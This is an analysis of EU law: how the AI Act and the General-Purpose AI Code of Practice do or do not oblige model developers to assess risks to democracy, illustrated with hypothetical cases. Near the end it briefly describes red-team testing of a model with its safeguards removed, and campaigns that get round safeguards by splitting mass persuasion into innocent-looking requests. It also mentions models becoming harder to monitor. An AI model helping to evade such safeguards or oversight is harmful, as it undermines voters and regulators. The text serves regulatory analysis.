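# Risks to democracy and the rule of law as legal duties on AI model developers

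## What are the rules, and what would a workable duty contain?

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) regulates how companies develop, sell and use artificial intelligence. It entered into force in August 2024, and its provisions take effect in stages. It covers any company that places AI on the European market, wherever the company is based. Most of the Act works like product safety law and sorts AI products by their intended use. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, lists nine banned practices, including social scoring, in its overview *AI Act*. Sensitive uses, such as marking exams or sifting job applications, face stricter requirements. Late in the negotiations, lawmakers added separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which have no single intended use (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). Developers of the most capable of these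 models must assess and reduce risks to society as a whole, and the Act's preamble includes harm to democratic processes among those risks.

Whether a company can comply with such a broad duty, and whether an official can check that it has, depends first on who holds the duty and exactly what it requires.

### From the model to the voter

A general-purpose AI model is software that can do many tasks and that companies can build into many products. An AI system, such as a chatbot, is the product people use. It combines a model with an interface, standing instructions and often tools such as web search.

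Suppose a town wants to answer residents' questions online. One company has trained a model and sells access to it. A small software firm builds an assistant on that model by adding a chat window, writing the instructions and connecting the assistant to the town's web pages. The town puts the assistant on its site. A resident asks it for the deadline for requesting a postal ballot, gets the wrong date and posts it in a neighbourhood group on a social network, where a few thousand people see it.

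A model's provider is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the market under their own name. Here, that is the company that trained the model. The software firm is the provider of the AI system, and the town, which uses the system, is the deployer. The social network is a platform, and its duties come mainly from a different law, the Digital Services Act. The resident, who acts privately, has no duties under the AI Act. The wrong date may have come from the model, if it learned an old deadline in training, or from the assistant, if it fetched last year's page. In either case, only the model's provider has the duties on risks to society that the rest of this section describes. The model layer is what that provider can test or change, both in the model itself and in how it releases the model.

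In practice, one company often fills two roles in the chain. OpenAI develops both the chatbot ChatGPT and the models inside it, so it is the provider of both. An amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 took account of such cases. CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* that the AI Office now has exclusive responsibility for overseeing systems whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises model providers. A firm that adapts someone else's model usually stays outside the model rules. Under the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, it becomes a model provider only if it modifies the model significantly.

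### Systemic risk and the four duties

The duties depend on the term "systemic risk", which Article 3(65) of the Act defines by three conditions. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, the series of companies and users who passed on the wrong ballot deadline. That error would probably not meet the first condition, because people and much weaker models also get dates wrong.

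This definition does not contain the word "democracy", but Recital 110, in the preamble to the EU AI Act, lists negative effects on democratic processes among the systemic risks, along with major accidents and disruptions of critical sectors. Recitals help courts interpret a law but create no duties of their own, and lawyers disagree about how much legal weight this one has.

It is hard to establish directly whether a model's capabilities match those of the most advanced models, so *Article 51* of the EU AI Act adds a proxy. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once the computation used to train it passes a set amount, currently 10^25 floating-point operations (single pieces of arithmetic, such as one multiplication). A machine doing a billion of these every second would need more than 300 million years to reach the threshold. Evaluations and benchmarks can also bring a model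 into the category, as can a decision by the Commission, made on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

The figure measures only the size of the training effort. It determines which companies must look for systemic risks but doesn't affect which risks they will find. The group is meant to be small. The safety rules in the EU's code of practice were drafted on the stated assumption that there would be about 5 to 15 providers.

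Providers in this group have four duties under the EU AI Act's *Article 55*:

- They must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave, and the provider must document it.
- They must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including the sources of those risks, whether they stem from the model's development, its release or its use.
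- They must keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures.
- They must protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

Any duty to protect democracy would rest mainly on the requirement to assess and mitigate risks. That requirement covers risks from the model's use, including those that arise long after the provider releases it.

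### What signing the Code does

Article 55 is worded abstractly, and the Act leaves much of the detail to codes of practice. Independent experts wrote the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), which was published on 10 July 2025. Its safety and security chapter covers the Article 55 duties. Signing is voluntary, and the signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

Law firms have described the legal effect of signing the code differently. William Fry, in *EU Publishes Final Draft of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, wrote that the Commission would treat signing as "strong proof of compliance". DLA Piper (2025) wrote that adherence brings no legal presumption of conformity. A company with that presumption counts as compliant unless someone shows that it is not.

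The text of the Act supports DLA Piper's reading. Article 55(2) of the EU AI Act lets providers rely on a code "to demonstrate compliance". It gives a presumption of conformity only to providers that follow harmonised standards, which are European technical standards adopted at the Commission's request, and only for the duties those standards cover. *The EU AI Act and General Purpose AI Models*, by the law firm DAC Beachcroft, reports that the Commission has taken the same position on the Code. Following the Code is therefore evidence of compliance, probably good evidence, but the Commission may still check whether a provider has met its duties.

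The European Commission will focus on whether signatories keep to the Code. Providers that do not sign must show compliance by other adequate means, such as an analysis comparing their own measures with the Code's, and they may face more requests for information and model access. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for demonstrating compliance. *Article 56* of the EU AI Act also allows the Commission to go further and give a code "general validity within the Union" through an implementing act. The Commission's web page on the Code, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), mentions only the finding of adequacy.

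The binding duty is in the Act. The European Commission says the Code "does not impose obligations", and the fines that the Commission has been able to impose since 2 August 2026 are for breaches of the Act. A provider could therefore follow the Code fully and still be held responsible for a systemic risk that the Code does not cover.

### Democratic processes and the rule of law

The AI Act defines neither of these terms. A working definition of democratic processes can start from the Venice Commission's *The Updated Rule of Law Checklist* (2025). The Venice Commission advises on constitutional law within the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, and its Checklist is a long set of questions for judging the state of a country's legal order. It describes democracy as the people's involvement in how a society deliberates and decides. On that basis, democratic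 processes comprise:

- elections, from registration to the count;
- public debate, in which people form opinions and hear those of others;
- participation between elections, for example in consultations on draft laws;
- checks on power by opposition parties, courts, electoral commissions and other bodies that can stand up to the majority of the day.

This fourfold list is assembled from the Checklist, which supports each item but does not present the list as a definition. The Venice Commission treats meaningful public debate as essential to a democratic society, recommends public consultation on major reforms, and asks whether the law protects elections from undue influence by powerful private actors. In the 2025 update, it also made checks and balances a separate benchmark because the years since the first edition had shown their importance.

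For the rule of law there is a definition in binding EU law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU, Euratom) 2020/2092* (2020) allows the EU to suspend payments to a member state when breaches of the rule of law there threaten the EU budget, and a power of that kind needs a definition. In plain words, its main elements are these:

- legality: public authorities act within the law, and lawmaking is transparent, accountable and democratic;
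- legal certainty: people can find out what the law is and rely on it;
- no arbitrary power: the executive cannot act as it pleases;
- independent courts: people have access to impartial judges who can protect their rights;
- equality before the law.

The regulation also includes the separation of powers, which overlaps with the checks on power in the definition of democratic processes. The Checklist's headings are much the same. They carry some weight because the European Court of Human Rights and the EU's Court of Justice both use the Checklist as a point of reference, according to the Venice Commission's online summary, *The Rule of Law Checklist*.

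Both texts are designed for judging states, which makes them hard to apply to developers. In the regulation, the signs of a breach include endangering the independence of judges, failing to correct unlawful official decisions and limiting legal remedies. A software company does none of these things, at least not directly. The 2025 Checklist partly closes this gap. In it, the Venice Commission now asks whether a country has a governance framework for private providers of AI systems, and it wants that framework to include prior assessments of the risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. But the question is still addressed to a state about its legislation, and the Checklist does not specify what a provider should test in such an assessment.

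### Five parts of a workable duty

A duty needs five parts before a company can carry it out and a regulator can check it. A limit on mercury in a factory's waste water has all five.

1. A defined protected interest. The limit protects the health of people who eat fish from the river.
2. A path from the source to the harm (for AI, from the model to the harm). Bacteria in the water turn mercury into methylmercury, which builds up in fish and damages the nervous systems of people who eat them.
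3. Something measurable. A laboratory can determine the concentration of mercury in a sample from the outflow pipe.
4. A threshold of acceptability. The factory's permit contains a maximum concentration.
5. A measure within the company's power that a regulator can check. The factory can treat its waste water, and an inspector can examine the equipment and take a sample of her own.

The inspector measures mercury at the factory's discharge pipe, so nobody has to prove that it made a particular person ill or separate it from the mercury of another factory upstream. The limit rests on earlier scientific work on how mercury gets from the pipe to the patient. Toxicologists can estimate what each dose does, but someone still had to decide how much risk to accept and at what cost to industry, so the threshold is not purely a scientific result. A pass or fail on an agreed test would also count as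 measurable, so not every duty needs a quantity as neat as a concentration.

The instruction "do not damage democracy" does not define the interest it protects, because "democracy" covers elections, debate, participation and checks on power, which can conflict. If a model helps ten thousand residents write well-argued objections to a planning decision, and the council's staff can no longer read them all, it is unclear whether participation has grown or suffered. The instruction also does not specify how the harm would occur. A wrong ballot deadline and a flood of invented commentators would reach voters by different routes, through different companies, and would call for different precautions.

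Measurement is no easier. Researchers can track turnout or trust in parliament, but both also change with the economy, the candidates and recent scandals, so a change in either does not by itself measure a model's effect. Even when the EU judges one of its own member states under the 2020 regulation, the Commission has to make a "thorough qualitative assessment" based on court judgments and expert reports. The threshold cannot be zero influence, because persuasion is a normal part of politics and newspapers influence elections too. Finally, the instruction does not specify what the provider must do. In the town example, the model's provider does not write the assistant's instructions, rank the posts on the social network or count the votes, and an inspector who visited its offices would have nothing to sample.

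Article 55 is only modestly better than this bare instruction. It requires evaluations and documentation, so the AI Office can at least check that an assessment exists, and the words "reasonably foreseeable" in the definition of systemic risk exclude the wildest scenarios. But it does not specify which democratic interest a provider should examine, what unit to measure it in, or when the remaining risk is low enough. Carey's *Regulating Uncertainty* (2025) argues that the Act institutionalises uncertainty about systemic risk instead of resolving it. Christoph Winter, general editor of a new legal commentary on these provisions, makes the milder point that many of the most consequential provisions have more than one reasonable interpretation (Institute for Law & AI, *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law*, 2026).

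The legislature seems to have expected this, since it left most of the missing parts of the duty for the Code of Practice to supply. Under Article 56 of the EU AI Act, the AI Office and the AI Board must aim for codes of practice that identify the type and nature of the systemic risks, contain measures proportionate to their severity and probability, and include performance indicators where appropriate.

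## Does the EU AI Act oblige model providers to address risks to democracy?

The Act obliges model providers to address only some risks to democracy. Article 55 requires them to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", so a threat to democracy that falls outside that term creates no duty under the article, however serious it is. People who negotiated the Act and people who drafted the Code disagree about what falls outside. Most of the disagreement is about one condition in the definition, that a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models.

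On the narrow reading, this condition applies to each risk, so a provider may leave out any harm that does not come from abilities that only the most advanced models have. On the broad reading, the condition only helps determine which models are regulated. The provider of a regulated model must then assess every kind of harm in the definition, including harm to society as a whole, even if much older models could cause the same harm.

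The choice of reading matters a great deal for risks to democracy. Models could already invent quotations from politicians or get a polling date wrong several years ago, and the main change since then may be that more people ask them questions. The choice makes little difference for biological weapons, because a more capable model is plausibly a more dangerous assistant.

### The definition, clause by clause

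The settled way to interpret an unclear EU provision is to consider the ordinary meaning of its words, then the surrounding provisions and related law, then its purpose. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis of a different part of the Code, applies this method. It also draws on *effet utile*, the principle that a court should prefer a reading that gives a provision some practical effect.

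Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act defines "systemic risk" as a kind of "risk", which Article 3(2) defines as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. A risk in this sense has a size, so it can be greater in one model than in another.

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) identifies three possible meanings of the next phrase, "specific to the high-impact capabilities".

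- The category of harm is new. Disinformation would count only if less advanced models could not produce it at all.
- The level of risk is significantly higher. The category may be old, but probability and severity together must be markedly greater in the most advanced models than in the others. This is the marginal-risk reading.
- The capability is merely present. The risk must come from something the most advanced models can do, such as writing text, even if every other model can do it too.

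Requiring a new category of risk would leave few risks to assess, because older models could already give some help with cyberattacks and disinformation campaigns. *Effet utile* counts against a reading with that result. Hacker and colleagues would like the mere presence of a risk to be enough, since that would cover false information and large-scale discrimination, but they reject this reading as an account of the current law. Article 51 ties high-impact capabilities to benchmarks and training compute, which makes sense only if the term means something more advanced than the ability to write a paragraph. That leaves the marginal-risk reading. Their conclusion deserves some weight because they would prefer a different one.

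The marginal-risk reading is still narrow, because it excludes any risk that is roughly as high in other models as in the most advanced ones, even if that risk is very high.

The next clause requires "a significant impact on the Union market". Taken literally, this test suits elections poorly, because a manipulated referendum can do serious harm without affecting the market. The phrase probably reflects the Act's legal basis, Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonise national rules for the sake of the internal market. Hacker and colleagues argue that "market" should be read more widely, to include the legal order that constitutes it, including fundamental rights. The wording partly supports this, since the definition allows the impact to arise "due to" negative effects on fundamental rights or society. But they concede that the wording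 isn't conclusive and that a provider or regulator may still have to show a separate effect on the market. They would delete the requirement.

Under the clause about impact, a risk's impact may be significant because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm. So lawmakers considered the number of people affected, but left it out of the clause about what the risk must be specific to. This is a good argument for the narrow reading.

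The last clause, that the risk "can be propagated at scale across the value chain", is the easiest to satisfy. It requires only that the risk could spread this way, and a model built into hundreds of products can repeat the same mistake in all of them.

Other scholars doubt that a close reading of the Act's definition of "systemic risk" will clarify much. The Chair AI Regulation's *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP* summarises work by the legal researcher Theodoros Karathanasis, who finds the definition ambiguous partly because it uses both "high-impact", which describes what a model can do, and "significant impact", which describes the effect on the market. Readers can easily confuse the two. He worries that providers will exploit this confusion, for instance by conceding that a risk is significant but denying that it is systemic.

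### What Recital 110 and Article 1 add

Recital 110 of the EU AI Act is the strongest textual support for a broad reading of providers' duties. Its examples of systemic risk include "any actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects on democratic processes", and it does not mention the frontier or older models.

A recital cannot remove a condition from an article, though. A defender of the narrow reading can argue that the recital lists the kinds of harm a systemic risk may lead to, and that each concrete risk must still pass the test in Article 3(65). This seems right. The recital doesn't establish that every harm to democracy is a systemic risk, but it does rule out the extreme position that none is, because its reference to democracy would then have no function.

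The recital's next sentence is more useful and gives each side some support. According to it, systemic risks "increase with model capabilities and model reach". Hacker and colleagues treat the gradual increase as support for comparing levels of risk. The mention of reach supports the broad side, since it means that the size of a model's audience also increases systemic risk. The same recital lists further influences, including misuse, "model reliability" and "model fairness". Reliability would be a strange thing to list if systemic risk came only from abilities at the frontier, because an unreliable model is not a more capable one.

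The recital later mentions disinformation that threatens democratic values, but as one of the concerns that international approaches have identified. This is weaker support than the direct reference to democratic processes.

Under Article 1, which is part of the binding text, the Act's purpose includes a high level of protection for fundamental rights, "including democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection". This supports the broad reading of Article 55. The support is limited, however, because Article 1 describes the whole Act, and other parts serve the same purpose. For example, the list of high-risk AI systems includes systems intended to influence how people vote. Article 1 also names support for innovation as an aim, which favours a narrower reading.

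The strength of the purpose argument depends on how well those other parts work. The European Partnership for Democracy, which campaigns for stronger safeguards for elections, is sceptical that they work well. Its *Democracy and Electoral Processes* (2025) points out that the high-risk category covers only systems "intended" to influence a vote, and that intent is hard to prove for a tool with many uses. A general chatbot that misinforms voters by accident would normally fall outside it. One could conclude that Article 55 ought to fill this gap, or that lawmakers left it on purpose, or at least voted for a text that contained it.

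The AI Act provides weaker support for a duty to address risks to the rule of law than for one covering risks to democracy, because Article 1 mentions the rule of law but Recital 110 does not. A duty to assess a model's effects on courts or public administration must therefore be based on one of two terms in the definition of systemic risk: "fundamental rights", which include the right to a fair trial, or "society as a whole".

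### The quarrel over the Code's list of risks

The dispute began to matter in practice when the Code's drafters had to list the risks every signatory must assess. Their first draft, in November 2024, had separate entries for large-scale persuasion and manipulation, with election interference as an example, and for large-scale discrimination. A second draft followed in December.

The third draft, in March 2025, divided risks into two lists. Signatories had to assess the "selected" risks. The drafters put risks to fundamental rights on the other list, which Carey quotes as "other types of risk for potential consideration". The draft applied the narrow reading to this second list by requiring providers to go further only if a risk was "specific to the high impact capabilities" of the models.

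Carey attributes the demotion to who defined the risks. When a law leaves that task to technical experts and companies, he argues, they tend to keep the risks that they can quantify and model by technical means. He describes threats to democracy as abstract, diffuse and hard to quantify, so on his account they were always likely to be demoted. This is a plausible account of the incentives, but it can't show what the drafters intended, and they had a legal argument as well as a technical one.

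Eight people who had negotiated the Act responded with a letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission Vice-President responsible for technology. They included Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the Act, and Carme Artigas, who had represented the member states during Spain's presidency of the Council. The other six were current or former members of Parliament. The parliamentarians came from four political groups, including the centre-right and the Greens.

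They objected that the draft made it voluntary to assess various risks to fundamental rights and democracy, and wrote that the negotiators had never intended this. They argued that a model enters the regulated group through either its capabilities or its size and reach, and that its provider must then assess all the harms in the definition, without asking again whether each is significant enough. They compared this with the Digital Services Act, where a platform's size determines whether it has duties and a separate list determines which risks it must assess. In their view, the drafters had confused the criteria for choosing models with the risks those models pose.

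The letter's examples are more persuasive than its legal argument. One is a leading provider that adopts more extreme political positions. Any company can choose to slant any model, old or new, because doing so requires no advanced capabilities. On a strict narrow reading, a company could therefore slant Europe's most popular chatbot before an election without creating a systemic risk. Lawmakers are unlikely to have intended this, since they wrote "democratic processes" into Recital 110.

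The letter is weaker evidence of what the law means, because courts interpret the text that the legislature adopted, not what some negotiators remember a year later. The comparison with the Digital Services Act can also count against the broad reading. That law has no definition of systemic risk and no condition about the most advanced platforms, and lawmakers who wanted the same arrangement could have copied it. The broad reading also gives the words "specific to" very little effect, because Article 51 already uses high-impact capabilities to determine which models are covered.

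The negotiators also cited case law requiring the essential rules of EU legislation to be set out in the legislation itself. This is a reason the Code cannot narrow the duty, but it does not help establish how broad the duty was in the first place.

*Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the European office of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, objects to a two-stage test. A model must first cross the threshold for systemic risk, and then someone must show that the particular risk comes from its high-impact capabilities. CDT considers the second stage superfluous because Recital 111 calls for thresholds that are "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and the associated systemic risk. In its view, a model that has crossed the threshold has already shown an increased potential for high impact. CDT adds that the most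 advanced models amplify existing risks through their scale as well as through new abilities.

CDT also cites neighbouring provisions. Providers must report serious incidents, including breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The Commission may write its own rules if technical standards neglect fundamental rights, and CDT argues that it would be strange if the Code could neglect them. These provisions show that lawmakers wanted the model rules to cover rights. It is less clear that they change the meaning of "systemic risk", since "serious incident" is defined separately. One could just as well infer that lawmakers named rights violations where they wanted them covered without further conditions.

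CDT also argues that some rights risks qualify even under the narrow test, because they grow with capability. It cites research on African-American English in which larger models understood the dialect better but also showed more prejudice against its speakers. Nearly all of CDT's argument concerns fundamental rights, and it applies to elections only where the harm has the same structure.

Hacker and colleagues agree with the negotiators that someone confused which models to regulate with which risks to assess, but they find the confusion in the Act itself. They think lawmakers may well limit the duties to a small group of companies, for example to spare smaller firms or to concentrate enforcement, but that the Act should then state this as a limit on who is covered. Instead, the Act builds the limit into the definition of systemic risk. If they are right, the Code's drafters didn't invent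 the narrow reading.

The final Code, in July 2025, softened the third draft but kept its test for systemic risk. Signatories now have to consider all five types of risk from the definition, including risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, but a risk still counts as systemic only if it is specific to high-impact capabilities. The Code mentions democratic processes in its entry on harmful manipulation, one of the four risks that every signatory must assess. The entry concerns the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", and it warns that models which are much better at persuasion, deception or personalised targeting "could undermine democratic processes and fundamental rights". According to the European Partnership for Democracy, the Code deals with risks to democracy only in that entry. The organisation wanted a separate category for civic discourse and elections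 that would cover, among other things, false information about voting procedures.

When the Code came out, the chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* issued an accompanying statement. They called specificity to frontier capabilities "the core component" of the definition of systemic risk, and asked the Commission to publish enforcement priorities that clearly limit the duties to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". They asked for this partly because they had written the chapter for a handful of companies but expected the compute threshold to capture hundreds of models within a few years, most of them far from the frontier.

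That concern is reasonable, but it is mainly about how many companies have duties, and the Commission could address it by raising the threshold, as the chairs also suggested. It does not follow that the remaining companies should assess fewer risks. The chairs' request also suggests that the Act does not plainly limit the duties to frontier risks, since they would otherwise have had little need for the Commission to announce it.

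Awkwardly, their position also means that the threshold for "high-impact" rises as the most advanced models improve. Hacker and colleagues call this a moving target problem. When better models appear, an older one can drop out of the category although its risks and uses are unchanged. A model that was among the most persuasive in the world in one election year might no longer count as having a systemic risk of manipulation by the next, even with the same users and abilities.

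The Code does not settle the dispute, because it refers readers back to the Act's definitions. Under its recitals, readers who are in doubt about the list of risks should interpret it in good faith in light of Article 3(2) of the Act, on risk, and Article 3(65), on systemic risk.

### The Commission's position, and what happened in 2026

The Commission took a position closer to the chairs', at least in its most formal document. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (18 July 2025) describe systemic risks as "specific to the most advanced general-purpose AI models" and the extra obligations as aimed at assessing and mitigating "those risks". Hacker and colleagues read a later passage the same way, as excluding generic abilities such as text generation from the high-impact capabilities.

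The wording in the Commission's guidelines differs slightly from the Act's, under which the risk must be specific to the *capabilities* of advanced models rather than to the *models*. A danger that exists only because the leading chatbots have so many users could therefore qualify under the guidelines but not under the Act. This difference is weak support for a legal argument, however, because the passage in the guidelines is an introductory summary and cites Article 3(65) of the Act as its source.

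The Commission's other statements are less strict. It says on a question-and-answer page that crossing the compute threshold suggests a model could have a significant impact through its reach or through harm to fundamental rights or society. This resembles the negotiators' view that designation settles the matter. A summary of the guidelines on the news site EUbusiness lists risks to fundamental rights first among its examples of systemic risks that providers must assess.

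The guidelines do not bind providers, and the European Commission acknowledges in them that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so for now they are the best indication of how the Act will be enforced against providers.

Neither the July 2026 amendment to the Act nor the first enforcement of the duties that year seems to have resolved the dispute. The amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, was the obvious place to rewrite the definition. The law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* describes later deadlines for high-risk systems, new prohibited practices, clarifications of scope and simplifications. The AI Office's wider supervisory role changes who questions providers but leaves open which risks the questions may cover. Article 51 still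 opens with the same classification rule in the consolidated version that Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces.

Enforcement could also clarify the matter, since the Commission has to decide what to ask providers about. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, with additional questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. In November the Commission followed up with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many safety incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. These questions concern cyberattacks and loss of control,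 which count as systemic risks on either reading, so the answers will not help decide between the two.

The Commission did address elections that month, but under the Digital Services Act. The Brussels Times' *New EU push targets AI-fuelled threats to election integrity* (2026) describes draft guidelines that focus on generative AI but apply to very large platforms and search engines. This fits the Code's drafters' argument in the third draft that other laws are better suited to many of these risks.

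Scholars have not settled the question either. The new Cambridge Commentary began in April 2026 with the Act's chapter on general-purpose models, which includes Articles 51 and 55. It is designed to set out the strongest arguments on each side. Its contributors state a preference where they have one, but the Institute for Law & AI, which co-publishes it, does not promise a single preferred interpretation.

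### A test case: the same error rate, a much larger audience

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an older model gets one in twenty questions about voting wrong. People in the EU ask it 100,000 such questions before an election, and it gives 5,000 wrong answers about deadlines, polling stations or identity documents. A newer model, trained with far more compute, has the same error rate. But it has become the standard assistant on phones and in search, so it receives 20 million questions and gives a million wrong answers. If each wrong answer does the same harm, the newer model does 200 times as much damage despite being just as accurate.

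On the broad reading, the provider clearly must assess this risk, because the newer model belongs to the regulated group, a million misinformed voters are a foreseeable negative effect on society, and the error can spread through every product that uses the model. The assessment need not be burdensome, since the Code requires its depth to be proportionate to the risk. A provider could start by measuring the error rate.

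On the strict narrow reading, a model's wrong answer about a postal ballot is clearly not covered, because neither answering such a question nor getting it wrong takes an advanced ability. The Code's entry on harmful manipulation doesn't cover it either, because nobody is strategically distorting anyone's beliefs.

The marginal-risk reading is difficult to apply because the result depends on whether one measures risk per answer or across the whole population. The two models carry the same risk per answer, so on that measure no risk is specific to the newer one, but the newer model's risk across the population is 200 times greater. Article 3(2) defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, without specifying which measure to use.

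Hacker and colleagues discuss two cases close to this one, discrimination and false information, and treat them differently. They find mixed evidence on whether larger models are more biased, but still conclude that discrimination counts as a systemic risk, partly because people use the most advanced models so widely. For false information, they note that error rates tend to fall as models improve, and they see at best "a narrow road" to recognition as a systemic risk. Their argument for recognition is that an advanced model may state its errors more convincingly and attach sources that look correct. They do not consider wide use here, though it is hard to see why it should count for discrimination but not for wrong polling dates.

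Perhaps the cause of the larger audience should matter. If people chose the newer model because it is much more capable, its reach and the extra million errors are in some sense products of its capabilities. If they use it because a phone company installed it by default, the link to its capabilities is far weaker. The AI Office would have a hard time applying this distinction, since most popular models owe their success partly to their capabilities and partly to how they are distributed.

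Taken alone, the wording of the definition more naturally excludes risks that come from a model's reach rather than its capabilities. The definition already covers reach in its clause on impact, so it would be odd to count it again under capabilities. A provider that left out such a risk could also cite the Commission's guidelines. But this narrow reading looks wrong if the Commission has designated a model because of its reach. Article 51 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission classify a model as posing systemic risk if its impact is equivalent to that of the most capable models, and the criteria in Annex XIII include its number of users, with 10,000 registered business users in the EU as one benchmark. If the Commission designated a model on that basis, the narrow reading would excuse the provider from assessing the effects of the reach that led to the designation. A court that takes seriously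 the principle of *effet utile*, under which EU law should be read so that it is effective, should resist that reading.

The case is much clearer if the facts change slightly. If the newer model backs its wrong dates with invented links to an electoral commission, and voters believe it more often than they believed the old one, the risk per answer has risen and the marginal-risk reading covers it. If someone can use the model to hold thousands of tailored conversations that talk people out of voting, and older models could not do this convincingly, the provider must assess the risk even on a strict narrow reading.

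## What does the Code of Practice ask of developers, and what have they done?

The Code's opening objectives repeat the Act's aim of protecting democracy and the rule of law (Zacherl, 2025, *Code of Practice*, an unofficial online edition). The safety chapter mainly determines what developers must do about that objective. It turns Article 55 into ten commitments, each with more detailed measures. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text.

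Before placing a model on the market, a signatory must identify the systemic risks, analyse each one and decide whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it must reduce them and repeat the steps. The signatory sets out its general method in a framework and its findings about a particular model in a Model Report, and must give both to the AI Office.

### One persuasive model, from the first list to release

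A hypothetical company is about to release a model that is unusually good at political conversation. The model can talk with hundreds of thousands of people a day and adapt each conversation to what the person has said about their job, rent or children's school. A party could use it to win votes, and someone else could use it to persuade that party's supporters not to vote.

Measure 2.1 requires every signatory to assess four specified risks. Harmful manipulation is one of them, so the company doesn't have to decide whether this is a systemic risk. The entry on manipulation covers attempts to influence large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, and it emphasizes long exchanges and influence that people cannot reasonably detect, which fits the example almost exactly.

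The Code's glossary defines deception as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs, but it doesn't define distortion, so the entry's phrase "strategic distortion" is open to interpretation. For example, a model might make only true statements but choose the ones most likely to persuade each voter. The company has to decide whether this counts as strategic distortion, even though a campaign manager would consider it good canvassing.

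Measure 2.2 then requires scenarios. The company might describe a political party using the model to contact undecided voters in the last fortnight of a campaign, a foreign agency using it to pose as local residents, and a lobbyist using it on a minister's advisers. The number of scenarios and their level of detail need only be "appropriate". Later work builds on these scenarios, so a company that thinks only of foreign agencies will test whether the model agrees to impersonate people, and may never measure what an ordinary political party could do with it.

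Next, under Measure 3.1, the company collects information that doesn't depend on its own model. The Code's suggested methods include literature reviews, market analyses, expert interviews and community consultations. Useful facts would include how many voters decide late, how effective human canvassers are, and what rival models can already do.

Measure 3.2 requires model evaluations that are at least state of the art. For example, the company could ask a thousand volunteers for their views on a tax proposal, let half of them talk with the model, give the other half a leaflet, and then ask everyone again. Under the Code's third appendix, the testers must draw out the model's full ability, with at least the skill that a real misuser would have. They may need a version with most of its safeguards removed, because one that refuses to campaign would reveal little about that ability. They must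 also show that the result holds outside the laboratory. That is hard for elections, because voters can leave a conversation that volunteers have agreed to finish, and a result from one country may not carry over to another.

Qualified outsiders must also evaluate the model, unless the company has searched properly and found none, or the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The second exemption applies only if the company foresees no materially different scenario, the new model scores no higher than the earlier one on short benchmarks of general and risk-specific ability, and there is no other reason to expect more risk. For manipulation, this exemption can be only as reliable as the benchmark used to measure persuasive ability.

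Under Measure 3.3, risk modelling means working out how the model could lead to the harm, and Measure 3.4 requires an estimate of the harm's probability and severity. In an example with made-up figures, the party campaign reaches 400,000 undecided voters. In the company's test, 3 in every 100 people moved to the side the model argued for, which would mean 12,000 of those voters. If half of them drift back by polling day, 6,000 votes remain, enough to decide a close regional contest but not to change a landslide.

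Only the 3 in 100 figure comes from testing the model. The company has to guess how many people will reply, how long the effect will last and how close the race will be. If the opposing party uses the same model, the effects of the two campaigns may also partly cancel out. Perhaps for this reason, the Code allows an estimate to be a single word, such as "moderate", instead of a number. An official can easily check that the company has given an estimate, but would need the reasoning behind it to check whether it is right.

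Under Measure 4.1, the company uses the earlier steps to decide whether the risk is acceptable. For a specified risk, it must define measurable risk tiers based on what models can do, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. In the example, a model in the lowest tier might persuade no better than a leaflet, one in the middle tier as well as a trained canvasser, and one in the top tier clearly better than the canvasser. The company must explain why its model's tier is acceptable and leave a safety margin in case tests are weak or safeguards fail. Under Measure 4.2, it may release the model only if the risk is acceptable.

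The Code thus requires companies to set a threshold, which Article 55 does not, but lets them choose the level. Two signatories with equally persuasive models could reach opposite decisions and both follow the Code, as long as each can justify its decision.

Measure 5.1 lists safeguards for a company to use if the risk is too high. The company could train the model to refuse to pose as a human voter, filter requests for mass political messaging, or at first give access only to customers it has vetted. It could also decide not to publish the model's parameters, the numbers that make up the trained model, since anyone who downloads them can run the model unsupervised. The safeguards have to withstand people who try to get round them, which is difficult here because a campaign can divide its work into thousands of requests that look innocent, such as requests for a friendly chat about rents.

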